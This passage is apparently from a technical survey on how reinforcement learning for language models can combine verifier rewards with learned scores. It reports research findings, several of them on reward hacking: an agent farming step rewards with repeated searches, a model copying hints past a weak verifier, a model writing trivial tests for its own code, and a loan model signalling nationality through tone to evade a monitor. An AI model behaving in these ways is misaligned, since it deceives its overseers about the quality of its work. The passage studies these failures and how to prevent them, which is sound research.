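A tolerance fails too, because no single value both allows the detour and forbids delay. With γ = 0.9, the direct move at the start is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.729, so the tolerance must be at least 0.171 to allow the detour. Next to the goal, entering is worth 1 and bumping into the wall first is worth 0.9, so the tolerance must be below 0.1 to forbid delay. A tolerance large enough for the detour lets the agent bump into the wall forever, since each delay on its own is within the tolerance. A language model agent with a per-step tolerance could likewise keep taking steps that raise its learned score, as long as the task still looks solvable after each one.

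Tercan and Prabhu tried calculating values from the action the agent would actually take, but the values oscillated. While the agent heads straight for the goal, one delay loses little value and becomes acceptable. Once the agent starts to delay, the value of delaying falls until it is unacceptable, and the cycle begins again. Skalse and colleagues' algorithm avoids this oscillation by requiring very small tolerances, which makes the priority almost strict.

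Another remedy adds a running total to the state, such as how much of a travel budget a driver has left. Tercan and Prabhu prove that an ordinary single reward can then rank individual trips in the thresholded order. But the result covers only individual trips, and when outcomes are random, the average reward can still rank policies differently, as it did for X and Y.

### Changing the direction of the update

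Tercan and Prabhu's main proposal, the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm, works with gradients, the directions in which small parameter changes raise each objective fastest. For a success rate and a learned score, it would work as follows:

1. While the success rate is below its threshold, follow the success gradient alone.
2. Above the threshold, follow the learned-score gradient, but first rotate it if it makes too wide an angle with the success gradient.
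3. If success drops below the threshold again, return to the first step.

For example, suppose the success gradient is (1, 0) and the learned-score gradient is (−1, 2). Following the learned-score gradient would lower the success rate. Removing the conflicting part leaves (0, 2), and an infinitely small step in that direction does not change the success rate. Real steps are larger, and near a rounded peak in the success rate, even a step at right angles to the success gradient lowers it. The algorithm can therefore tilt the update further towards the success gradient, by an angle Δ that the developer chooses.

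With small enough steps, the algorithm provably improves the current objective without lowering more important ones, until no sufficiently safe direction remains. The proof assumes smooth, concave objectives, which neural network training doesn't generally have. In a maze task where the main objective was to avoid bad squares, seven of ten runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When the main objective was to reach the goal, only four of ten did. This second objective is more like a verifier's reward because its reward comes at the end.

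*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the thresholds. It considers only update directions that, to a first approximation, don't lower any objective, and chooses the one closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective. The lower-priority objective can therefore improve before the main one reaches its maximum, even with zero tolerance. But the chosen direction may not improve the main objective, so the method randomly chooses at each update how many of the top objectives to include. With two objectives, about half the updates would train on success alone.

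Qiu and colleagues tested their method on navigation tasks in which an agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, with ten runs per setting. Their method completed the objectives in the intended order. Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm got stuck because its thresholds were hard to set, and Skalse and colleagues' version of PPO kept failing to avoid the obstacle, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to the multiplier's settings. Without the random choice of objectives, Qiu and colleagues' own method reversed the priority of the two goals. Early attempts covered little of the map, and the resulting gradient estimates were so biased that harmful updates looked safe.

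Noise in the estimated success gradient has a similar effect. Suppose the learned-score gradient points directly against the true success gradient, and the estimate has a cosine similarity of c with the true success gradient. Projection then removes only a share c² of the harm, which is 81% when c = 0.9 and 9% when c = 0.3. A language model has billions of parameters and trains on perhaps a few thousand responses per update, so the estimate may be noisy, and the developer would need to check it before relying on projection.

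### Ties that never occur

Ranking policies strictly by their true success rates leaves the learned score unused, like a redundant goal in goal programming, and ranking them by estimated rates lets noise determine which policy comes first. Skalse and colleagues similarly warn that if the tolerance in their algorithm shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the agent may wrongly discard one of two equally good actions, so they advise reducing the tolerance very slowly. Tolerances are useful even without sampling noise. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), which plans with known probabilities, keeps every action within a small margin of the best before turning to the next objective.

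Choosing the size of the tolerance is still a matter of judgement. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), on agents that follow social norms, considers thresholds more controversial than strict priority because their values may be somewhat arbitrary. For a success rate, though, a developer can at least say what a tolerance means, such as one more failure per hundred tasks.

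### What a designer has to add

A developer who wants policy-level protection must choose a tolerance for the whole policy and a way to enforce it. One way is to make the weight large enough. To keep the loss to one percentage point, the developer needs w = 100 in the sum, or b of about 0.01 in the gate. Either choice also needs an algorithm that maximises the average reward without rescaling it within groups. This method requires no extra measurements, but it leaves the learned score with very little influence. In a group of failures, the gate gives no signal, and the sum gives a tiny signal compared with the one from a mixed group.

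The alternative is to give the learned score more influence and measure how the success rate changes. The developer trains a second policy on outcome reward alone, with the same amount of computation, and tests both on problems kept out of training. The policy trained with the learned score is acceptable only if the test shows, with high confidence, that any drop in its success rate relative to the second policy is within the tolerance.

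It takes many responses to show that one policy's success rate is less than one point below another's. If both policies succeed about half the time and responses are independent, a test at 95% confidence needs about 31,000 responses from each policy to have an 80% chance of confirming this when the policies are equally good. Allowing a loss of up to three points reduces the number to about 3,400 each. Using the same problems for both policies usually reduces it further. The developer should also compare success rates on each important type of problem, because gains on easy tasks can hide losses on hard ones.

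Putting correct answers first is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect the success rate. Training can protect it even if the reward sometimes ranks a wrong response above a correct one, and can fail to protect it even if the reward never does.

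## Should the learned score count when the answer is wrong?

A developer who puts correct answers first must still decide how to treat the wrong ones. A gate on success ignores their learned scores. A ranking uses the scores to order the wrong answers but keeps them all below every correct one. A fallback uses the scores only when every response has failed and the verifier can't separate them. The table shows what determines the update in a group of eight responses.

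| Rule | All eight wrong | Some right, some wrong | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | nothing | verdicts | nothing |
| Gate on success | nothing | verdicts, and scores of correct responses | learned scores |
| Ranking | learned scores | verdicts and all learned scores | learned scores |
| Fallback | learned scores | verdicts | nothing |

The choice matters most in the first column.

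### How often every response fails

If a policy solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | All wrong (%) | Mixed (%) | All right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85.1 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 5.8 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 99.2 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.0 | 57.0 | 43.0 |

The average success rate over a collection of problems can understate how many groups are all wrong, though. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) uses the same kind of formula as a reference point and stresses that it assumes equally hard problems. If a policy never solves half the problems and solves the other half 60% of the time, its average is 30%, but half its groups are all wrong, instead of the 6% expected if the problems were equally hard. Real collections look more like this. *VeriGate*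 reports that after one pass of GRPO training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still got no reward on 39.9% of the problems in the MATH training set. A model of the same size scored about 40% on MATH test problems after GRPO training, and at that rate equally hard problems would leave only 1.7% of groups without a success. On the harder DAPO-MATH collection, the share without reward was 78.2%.

GRPO gives groups with no correct answers as much influence as any others, because standardising makes the average squared advantage in a group equal to 1, whether the differences come from verdicts or from learned scores. At a success rate of 2%, if answers are ranked by verdict and then by learned score, the learned score alone determines the advantages in 85% of groups.

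### Gating on success

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, and paid for good reasoning only when the program worked. Response i earns

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{fmt}} + R_i^{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}(R_i^{\text{out}} = 1)\, R_i^{\text{proc}}$$

The format reward is 1 if the response separates its reasoning from its code as instructed. The outcome reward is 1 if the program passes every test. The last reward is a score between 0 and 1 that a learned model gives the reasoning. It is multiplied by the indicator, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise. To train the learned model, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write out the reasoning for a problem, then produce improved versions and damaged ones, for instance with a factual error inserted. The learned model was trained to score the better version in each pair higher.

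Average accuracy on the programming tests was 50.4% before training, 54.9% with format and outcome rewards, and 58.5% with the gated reward added. Responses on LiveCodeBench, one of those tests, were 23.4% shorter. A mathematics model improved from 48.0% to 51.5%. However, it did no better on MATH problems, and its gain on the AIME competition was two questions out of 30.

Fan and colleagues also tried two looser rules for 500 steps. One added the reasoning reward for every response, right or wrong, and the other multiplied it by the share of tests the program passed. Both did worse than the gate, and plain addition did worst. Under plain addition, the reasoning reward climbed almost to its maximum of 1 within 50 steps while accuracy stagnated.

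Plain addition weights the rewards equally, so among correctly formatted responses it could not rank a failed program above a correct one. The trouble must have come from somewhere else, most likely from comparisons between failed programs, where only a higher reasoning score could raise the reward.

The learned model was also fairly weak. On 219 human-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, it scored the sound one higher 62.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The gate limits the effect of its mistakes, which can only favour one working program over another. The bonus is as large as the outcome reward, so the earlier bound for gates gives only weak worst-case protection, but accuracy still rose.

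### A gate that opens too easily

A gate can also let the learned score count when an attempt falls short of success. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to fix problems in real software. The agent had 15 turns to run commands, edit files, search the web and submit its changes as a patch. The reward was 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed them, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for never submitting.

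Each turn could earn up to 0.4 more for correct format, a tool call that ran, and the choice of tool. Simple rules computed these step rewards, so the experiment is not direct evidence about learned scores, but it does show what dense rewards can do when success is very rare.

Adding all the rewards together gave the agent an incentive to waste time. Fifteen turns of valid but useless commands earned 6 points, or 4 after the penalty for not submitting, while submitting a wrong patch on the fifth turn earned 2. In training, the agent learned to repeat a text search until it ran out of turns.

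The gated version, Gated Reward Accumulation (G-RA), gave the step rewards only if the agent submitted a patch that changed something, even if it didn't work. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, averaged over three seeds.

| Training steps | Submitted, rewards added (%) | Submitted, G-RA (%) | Changed the code, G-RA (%) | Issues resolved, G-RA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
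| 0 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 67.0 | 23.8 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 12.4 | 79.0 | 22.2 | 0.2 |
| 75 | 9.0 | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the agent still resolved only about one issue in 500, no more than before. Almost all the improvement was in submitting something, and by step 100 the agent changed the code less often than at the start.

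Sun and colleagues also tried opening the gate only for patches that passed the tests. Submissions and code changes then improved more slowly than with a gate that opened for any submission. At a success rate of 0.2%, about 98% of groups of eight contain no success, so the strict gate rarely opened.

### The cold-start problem

This is the main weakness of gating on success, and *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports both sides of it. Verma trained a small agent to answer questions with a search tool. The reward began with F1, a rule-based measure from 0 to 1 of how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one. Verma added other rule-based terms: a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved passages, and penalties for too many tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

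Early in training, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By about step 1,000, the reward had risen to around 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The run later collapsed. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the run collapsed again.

The repair multiplied the sum B of the four extra terms by a gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

σ is the same squashing function as before, so the multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking.

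Verma prefers a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient training never differentiates the reward, so this doesn't help. The smooth gate does give different rewards for different degrees of partial success. Fan and colleagues got the opposite result with programs, where a gate based on the share of tests passed did worse than a strict one. Partial credit probably helps only when a partly correct answer is a real step towards a correct one.

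Three of the four extra terms in the formula are penalties, and the gate switches those off as well. An agent whose answer is completely wrong therefore gets no penalty for twenty redundant searches.

Verma warns that gating extra rewards on success fixes reward hacking but not cold starts. If almost every attempt fails, the gate blocks almost every extra reward, leaving a signal too sparse to learn from. Verma therefore advises using a strict gate only once the model sometimes succeeds. Before that, a developer can train on worked examples, give partial credit or begin with easier tasks. Verma would also always penalize malformed or unsafe actions, and would reward progress only when a program confirms it, for instance by checking that a form contains the right values.

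### Using the score only when everything fails

*VeriGate* takes nearly the reverse approach to a gate on success. If a group contains both right and wrong responses, it uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. It turns the PRM on only when all eight responses fail. Each step j of response i then gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, which the method standardises over every step in the group:

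$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

S_i is the number of steps in the response, and c̄ and σ(c) are the mean and standard deviation of the sums. Adding up later scores is meant to credit a step for the work it makes possible.

The abstract reports accuracy gains of about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 12% for one with 7 billion. These figures are averages of the relative gains on six tests, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on one test counts as an 84% gain. In percentage points, the average gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6. The smaller model's results, averaged over the same six tests, show where the gain comes from.

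| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Verdicts, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Verdicts, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| PRM score of the whole response, always | 10.0 |
| PRM score of the whole response, only when all fail | 26.7 |
| PRM step scores, always | 21.7 |
| PRM step scores, only when all fail (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Restricting the PRM to groups of failures made by far the largest difference, adding 16.7 points with whole-response scores and 6.1 with step scores. With that restriction in place, step-by-step credit added only 1.1 points. This is good evidence for letting the verifier decide whenever it can.

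VeriGate's result is much weaker evidence for using the PRM at all. Dr. GRPO uses no learned score, and it removes GRPO's length normalisation and division by the standard deviation. It came within 1.2 points of VeriGate. Without the AMC test, which supplied most of VeriGate's gain, Dr. GRPO would have been 0.9 points ahead.

In another experiment, the small model trained only on the 2,969 MATH problems on which all its attempts had failed after one pass of GRPO. Its average accuracy on the six tests was 14.9% with outcome rewards and 24.7% with VeriGate. The VeriGate score only matches that of ordinary GRPO on the full training set. Without a score for the untrained model, it is hard to tell whether VeriGate improved the model or merely avoided damaging it.

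### Signs of proxy exploitation

*VeriGate* also checked for exploitation with Math-Shepherd, a second PRM not used in training. The policy trained on whole-response scores averaged 0.51 on the training PRM and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, a clear sign that it had learned the training PRM's quirks. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively, and produced fewer wrong answers with high PRM scores.

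However, the verifier passed only 1.7% of the first policy's responses to the hard problems and 1.6% of the second's. VeriGate reduced proxy exploitation on these problems without raising the success rate.

One claimed safeguard in the method is that the advantages don't change if the policy finds a trick that raises every score for a prompt by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same factor. But the policy can still gain by writing longer responses. Suppose one failed response has two steps, another has four, and the PRM gives every step 0.5. Adding each step's score to those after it gives the first steps sums of 1.0 and 2.0, and advantages of −0.16 and +1.72. Training favours the opening of the longer response although none of its steps is better. The last step of each response gets −1.09 because nothing follows it, which could make the policy less likely to finish. A developer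 could avoid both effects by averaging the later scores instead of adding them.

A more serious problem is that the PRM is least reliable where this method relies on it most. Its scores matched correctness fairly well on ordinary MATH problems, but much less well on olympiad problems and on DAPO-MATH, where it gave low scores to many correct solutions. Most groups on DAPO-MATH also contained no correct solutions.

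### Reinforcing a wrong answer

When every answer in a group is wrong, scoring them normally reinforces some of them. In G3PO, the ranking method of Pronesti and colleagues, the best-scored of eight wrong answers gets an advantage of +2, as much as the best correct answer gets in any other group. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed response should never get a positive advantage. Under GRPO, a failed response gets one whenever it scores above the group's average, which is common early in training and on hard tasks.

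The objection is convincing if the policy can already produce correct answers sometimes, because making a polished mistake more likely leaves less probability for correct answers. It is less convincing when a failed attempt starts with the right steps. A score for the whole response can't reinforce those steps without also reinforcing the mistake that follows, but scores for each step can, in principle.

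A developer could cap the advantages of wrong answers at zero, so that the update lowers the probability of the worst failures and reinforces none. But lowering the probability of one wrong answer raises the probability of everything else, including nonsense as well as correct solutions.

### How much faster training becomes

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training a dense score saves. Despite its name, the "verifier" is a learned score in the sense used here. A language model rates an attempt on a 20-point scale, and the score is the average of all 20 ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of the single most likely rating. In pairs of attempts at computer tasks, one successful and one failed, the successful one scored higher about 78% of the time.

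Their first test used a robot policy on one simulated task, with five seeds. Adding the score at every time step let the policy reach the same success rate with about 1.8 times fewer environment steps, and raised its final success rate from 0.69 to 0.76. By default, however, the method added scores only to successful attempts. The larger of the two gains therefore supports adding the score only when an attempt succeeds, and provides little evidence about scoring failures.

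In the second test, Kwok and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH with groups of 16 responses, and gave every response, right or wrong, an added score for its reasoning, weighted at 0.1. Over three seeds, the model needed about 10% fewer updates to reach the same accuracy. That figure doesn't account for the compute used in scoring. Even the most efficient version of their comparison procedure needs about 30 comparisons for a group of 16, or roughly 1,900 for each update of 64 groups. They don't report how much of the saving came from groups in which every response failed.

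The clearest evidence for scoring failures is still HERO's ablation, despite the doubt about correct answers that the checker rejected.

### Problems the policy never solves

When the success rate is exactly zero, even a good dense reward may not be enough. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a path-finding puzzle. Ten branches of ten nodes each lead out from a centre, and the model has to write down the route to a given end point. The model never succeeded, even after training with each of the four methods they tried, including two that reward progress at each step.

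Like Math-Shepherd, those two methods judge a step by having a model finish the solution from it. If every completion fails, every step gets a value of 0 and none earns a reward. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore added helper models that could solve the puzzle 65% and 85% of the time. About half the steps or more then got a signal, but the policy still never solved a test puzzle, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the helpers were too different from the policy, and that rewarding steps from which a helper could finish didn't help because the policy couldn't finish from them.

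When half the training puzzles were easier ones with five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned the original task from outcome reward alone. On other easy puzzles, it learned habits that didn't carry over to the harder puzzle. With only two branches, it learned to try two and stop, and with very short branches, it learned to look the answer up directly.

*EmoGavel* (2026) uses an alternative that needs no learned score, for a task where the model chooses between two options. If every response in a group picks the wrong option, the method adds the right answer to the group with a positive advantage and gives each wrong response a negative advantage of the same size. This requires a complete correct response. For a mathematics problem, a developer often has only the final answer, and reinforcing that without a solution would teach the model to guess.

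### Matching the rule to the success rate

When both responses in a group of two fail, a learned score helps only if it picks the one that is better to learn from more than half the time. GRPO gives the higher-scored response an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however accurate the score is. If the score picks the better response with probability q, that response gets an average advantage of 2q − 1, which is 0.56 when q is 78% and 0.26 when q is 63%. At 50% the update is pure noise, and below 50% it favors the worse response on average.

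Kwok, Fan and their colleagues measured the 78% and 63% accuracies in tests that compared successful attempts with failed ones, or sound reasoning with flawed reasoning. Telling two failures apart is probably harder. A developer can test whether the score does this by cutting failed responses off partway, letting the policy finish each one several times, and checking whether the beginnings with higher scores lead to correct answers more often. This test works only on problems that the policy sometimes solves.

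If the policy solves most problems at least 30% of the time, few groups fail completely, so counting the learned score only for correct answers, or using the outcome reward alone, loses little. Using the learned score to rank wrong answers is also reasonable in this case if the score passes the test, because the verifier's reward still affects training in nearly every group.

When the success rate is only a few per cent, ignoring the failures wastes most of the computation, so using the learned score as a fallback is better, again if it passes. The fallback can be weakened. If the developer multiplies the advantages in all-wrong groups by 0.1 after standardising them, those groups supply about 5% of the total squared advantage at a success rate of 2%, instead of 85%. The fallback also fades as the policy improves, so it doesn't need a decay schedule.

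If the score fails the test, or the policy never solves the problem, the developer would do better to change the training problems than the reward. The choice should depend on the success rate for each problem, because difficulty varies widely within a collection and the average can hide a large group of problems on which no attempt succeeds.

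## What if the verifier is wrong or measures too little?

Every rule so far relies on the verifier to tell right responses from wrong ones, but verifiers sometimes reject correct responses and accept wrong ones. A checker that compares text may fail an answer of 1/2 because the key has 0.5, and the best rule-based checker in Tao and colleagues' tests rejected almost a third of the correct answers. These false rejections discourage good solutions and can teach the policy to write answers in whatever form the checker recognises.

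Other verifiers accept wrong work. For example, a program can pass every test in a suite but fail on inputs the tests don't cover. This fault is more dangerous over a long training run, because the policy can increase its reward by producing more of the wrong work that the verifier accepts.

A verifier can also be accurate and still measure too little. Ye, Yu and colleagues checked correct answers from a base model and found that about a quarter rested on flawed reasoning. A verifier that checks only final answers correctly passes these, so making it more accurate would not catch the flawed reasoning.

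Strict priority passes on all of the verifier's errors. A weighted sum can let the learned score offset some of them, but it may also overturn correct verdicts.

### When a pass should outrank any learned score

The following test, derived here from Bayes' rule, shows when that risk is worth taking. Let a be the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong responses it accepts. Let L(p) be the likelihood ratio of a learned score p, which is the share of correct responses that get that score divided by the share of wrong responses that do. If half of the correct responses and a tenth of the wrong ones get the top score, its likelihood ratio is 5.

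Suppose the two signals err independently given the truth. Among correct responses, the verdict then carries no information about the learned score, and the same holds among wrong ones. The odds that a response is correct are

$$\text{odds} = \begin{cases} o \cdot \dfrac{a}{f} \cdot L(p) & \text{if it passed} \\[2ex] o \cdot \dfrac{1-a}{1-f} \cdot L(p) & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

where o is the odds before either signal arrives, which are the same for every response to one prompt. Strict priority ranks responses by their probability of being correct if the least promising pass still has better odds than the most promising failure:

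$$\frac{a(1-f)}{f(1-a)} > \frac{L_{\max}}{L_{\min}}$$

The left side is the verifier's *odds ratio*, and the right side is the spread of the learned score. A higher score must also mean a higher likelihood ratio, or the order within each verdict will be wrong.

The table applies the test to two imaginary test suites for programs. It assumes that half of the policy's programs are correct.

| | Thorough suite | Thin suite |
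|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 20% | 60% |
| Verifier's odds ratio | 36 | 12.7 |
| Likelihood ratios of the learned score | 0.5 to 5 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Spread of the learned score | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of being correct: passed, lowest score | 69% | 28% |
| Chance of being correct: failed, highest score | 38% | 38% |

Only the thorough suite satisfies the condition. The thin suite accepts more of the correct programs, but strict priority with that suite would rank a program with a 28% chance of being correct above one with a 38% chance.

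Taking logarithms turns the odds into a sum, so a weighted sum with the right weights gives the best order in both cases. If the learned score runs from 0 to 1 and the logarithm of its likelihood ratio rises in a straight line, the best weight on the verdict is

$$w = \frac{\ln(\text{odds ratio})}{\ln(\text{odds ratio}) + \ln(\text{spread})}$$

This gives 0.61 for the thorough suite and 0.46 for the thin one. A weight above 0.5 reproduces strict priority, as it did for weighted sums in general, so the test is whether the best weight is above 0.5.

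Narrowly failing the test may do little harm. Suppose the thin suite's learned score has three levels. Of the correct programs, 10% score low, 40% middle and 50% high, while of the wrong programs, 40% score low, 50% middle and 10% high. Strict priority then misorders only about 1% of all pairs of programs, because few programs both fail the suite and get the top score.

A developer can estimate a, f and the likelihood ratios by having people check a few hundred responses, though the extreme scores will have the fewest examples. The independence assumption is a bigger worry, because a polished program with a subtle bug could both pass thin tests and get a high score from a reward model. The formula would then treat the pass and the score as independent evidence of quality, even though both result from missing the same bug. The developer can avoid the assumption by measuring whether, among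 the checked responses, passes with low scores are correct more often than failures with high scores. This takes many more labels, because only about 33 of every 1,000 programs would fail the thin suite and get the top score.

The odds ratio test can also miss a weak verifier. If a verifier never accepts wrong work, its odds ratio is infinite, and strict priority gives the right order however many correct answers it rejects. But the ratio is also infinite if the verifier never rejects correct work, even when it accepts 99% of wrong work and a pass is almost no evidence that the work is correct. So the developer has to check the false acceptance rate separately.

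### How training finds the gaps

The false acceptance rate can change even if nobody touches the verifier. If errors fell at random on right and wrong responses, with fixed rates a and f, a policy with success rate J would have a pass rate of

$$f + (a - f)J$$

Raising the pass rate would then always mean raising the success rate, though the signal would be weaker. A ten-point rise in the success rate would raise the pass rate by seven points with the thorough suite and by 3.5 with the thin one. But real verifiers tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of response, and training can make that kind more common. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) put models in four games with different loopholes, including rewards open to tampering, and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

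A developer therefore has to repeat the odds-ratio test during training, on fresh responses from the current policy. If the thorough suite still accepted 90% of correct programs and the learned score's spread stayed at 10, strict priority would stop giving the best order once the suite accepted more than 47% of incorrect programs.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a small task in which they could observe this. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing each of two digits with a pair of digits, and a six-digit string to apply it to. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 121122 becomes 122112122121. A response is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so a policy that copies the hint passes without doing the task.

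The experiment started with a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. The model then went through 20 rounds of GRPO, with two prompts per round and eight responses per prompt. On test prompts, averaged over five seeds, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in every seed. When the starting mixture contained fewer rejected answers, correctness ended at 0.5%.

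In these figures, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted rose from 56% to 99%. The odds-ratio test would not have detected this increase, because this verifier never rejects a correct answer.

The experiment shows that verified rewards can destroy a skill the model already has. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Moya and colleagues taught the model to copy hints beforehand, and wrong answers that the verifier accepted outnumbered correct answers when reinforcement learning began. In a simpler simulation, they directly set the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When that share was 50%, correctness fell throughout the run. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10% it rose throughout.

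### Why accepted errors can crowd out correct answers

Their theory explains the dependence on the starting share. Let p now be the probability that a response passes and q the share of passing responses that are wrong. Correctness is p(1 − q), so it falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1 - q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as errors take over the accepted responses, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses pass.

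To find when q grows, they divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, a vector s gives the change in the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Under idealised training with exact gradients, the share of errors grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. That could happen if learning the answer format makes both correct answers and accepted errors more likely, but helps the errors more. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because accepted errors influence the direction of the update in proportion to how common they are, which creates a feedback loop.

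In the simplest case, with one prompt and one possible response of each kind, the log of the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers changes at the rate (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), where p_H and p_G are their respective probabilities and p is the sum of the two. The ratio therefore shifts toward whichever is more common, although both earn the same reward. A language model shares its parameters across responses, so it may not follow this pattern exactly, but errors also prevailed in the experiment, where they started at 39.1% and correct answers at 30.5%.

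Moya and colleagues also prove that more data from the same verifier can't solve the problem. Suppose someone swapped the labels, so that the accepted errors were correct and the correct answers were errors. The prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients would stay the same. So no monitor that uses only this record can be guaranteed to detect accepted errors, and no correction based only on it can be guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. The result concerns guarantees that must hold for every possible labelling, but a developer who knows something about the task, such as that copying a hint is cheating, can rule out many labellings.

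Even under strict priority, a learned score is worth keeping if its training used independent labels, because it may supply information the verifier lacks. If the verifier accepts 99.4% of responses and the prompts are equally hard, about 95% of groups of eight contain only passes. Outcome reward alone produces no update from those groups, so under response-level priority the learned score would decide their updates. It would push the policy back towards real solutions if it recognised copied hints, but it would entrench the copying if it preferred them.

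### Auditing some of the passes

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to buy a better signal for a sample of responses. An *audit* reveals whether an accepted response is truly correct. Their method works as follows:

1. It audits each accepted response with a fixed probability.
2. From the errors it finds, it estimates the parameter change that would make accepted errors more common. Each error counts for more when audits are rarer, to make up for those that went unaudited.
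3. It removes the part of that change that would alter the acceptance rate.
4. It subtracts what is left from the ordinary GRPO update.

If the verifier never rejects correct work, the accepted responses are all the correct ones plus any incorrect ones it accepts by mistake. If the acceptance rate stays the same, fewer mistaken acceptances mean more correct responses.

Starting from the same model as before, this method reached 97.2% correctness when it audited every accepted response (about 293 audits per run) and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them (about 72). Without the third step, it did just as well by the end, reaching 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter audited. The third step helped mainly early on: after five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with it and 65.6% without it.

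The audits therefore produced most of the improvement, and a developer could use a simpler method to feed their results back into training. It is unclear how much effort audits would take on other tasks. Here a program could instantly compare all twelve digits, but an expert may need hours to audit a long proof or a software patch and may still reach the wrong verdict. The guarantee also assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work. If it does, the correction can reduce accepted errors and still lower total correctness, because the model may lose correct answers that the verifier rejects faster than it gains correct answers that the verifier accepts.

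### The case for approving steps in advance

Audits improve the outcome reward, but some researchers argue for limiting how far training optimises outcomes in the first place. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end reinforces every earlier step that helped to produce it. If one of those steps weakened the check, training reinforces that as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, and their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the incentive for it. For an action a in state s, it maximises only

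$$r^{I}(s, a) + r^{A}(s, a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an *approval* reward, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action led to. The policy can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer beforehand.

This is close to the opposite of giving outcomes priority. A verified result can reinforce the step that produced it, but it has no effect on earlier steps, whose rewards depend on a dense, fallible judgement.

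Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned a reward for passing those tests. The tests earned a reward for being valid and correct, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them, so its reward was high but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code. The difference appeared across ten seeds.

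Another setting involved correct results reached by bad means. A model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model from ordinary training avoided the penalty by hinting at nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then rejected the English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

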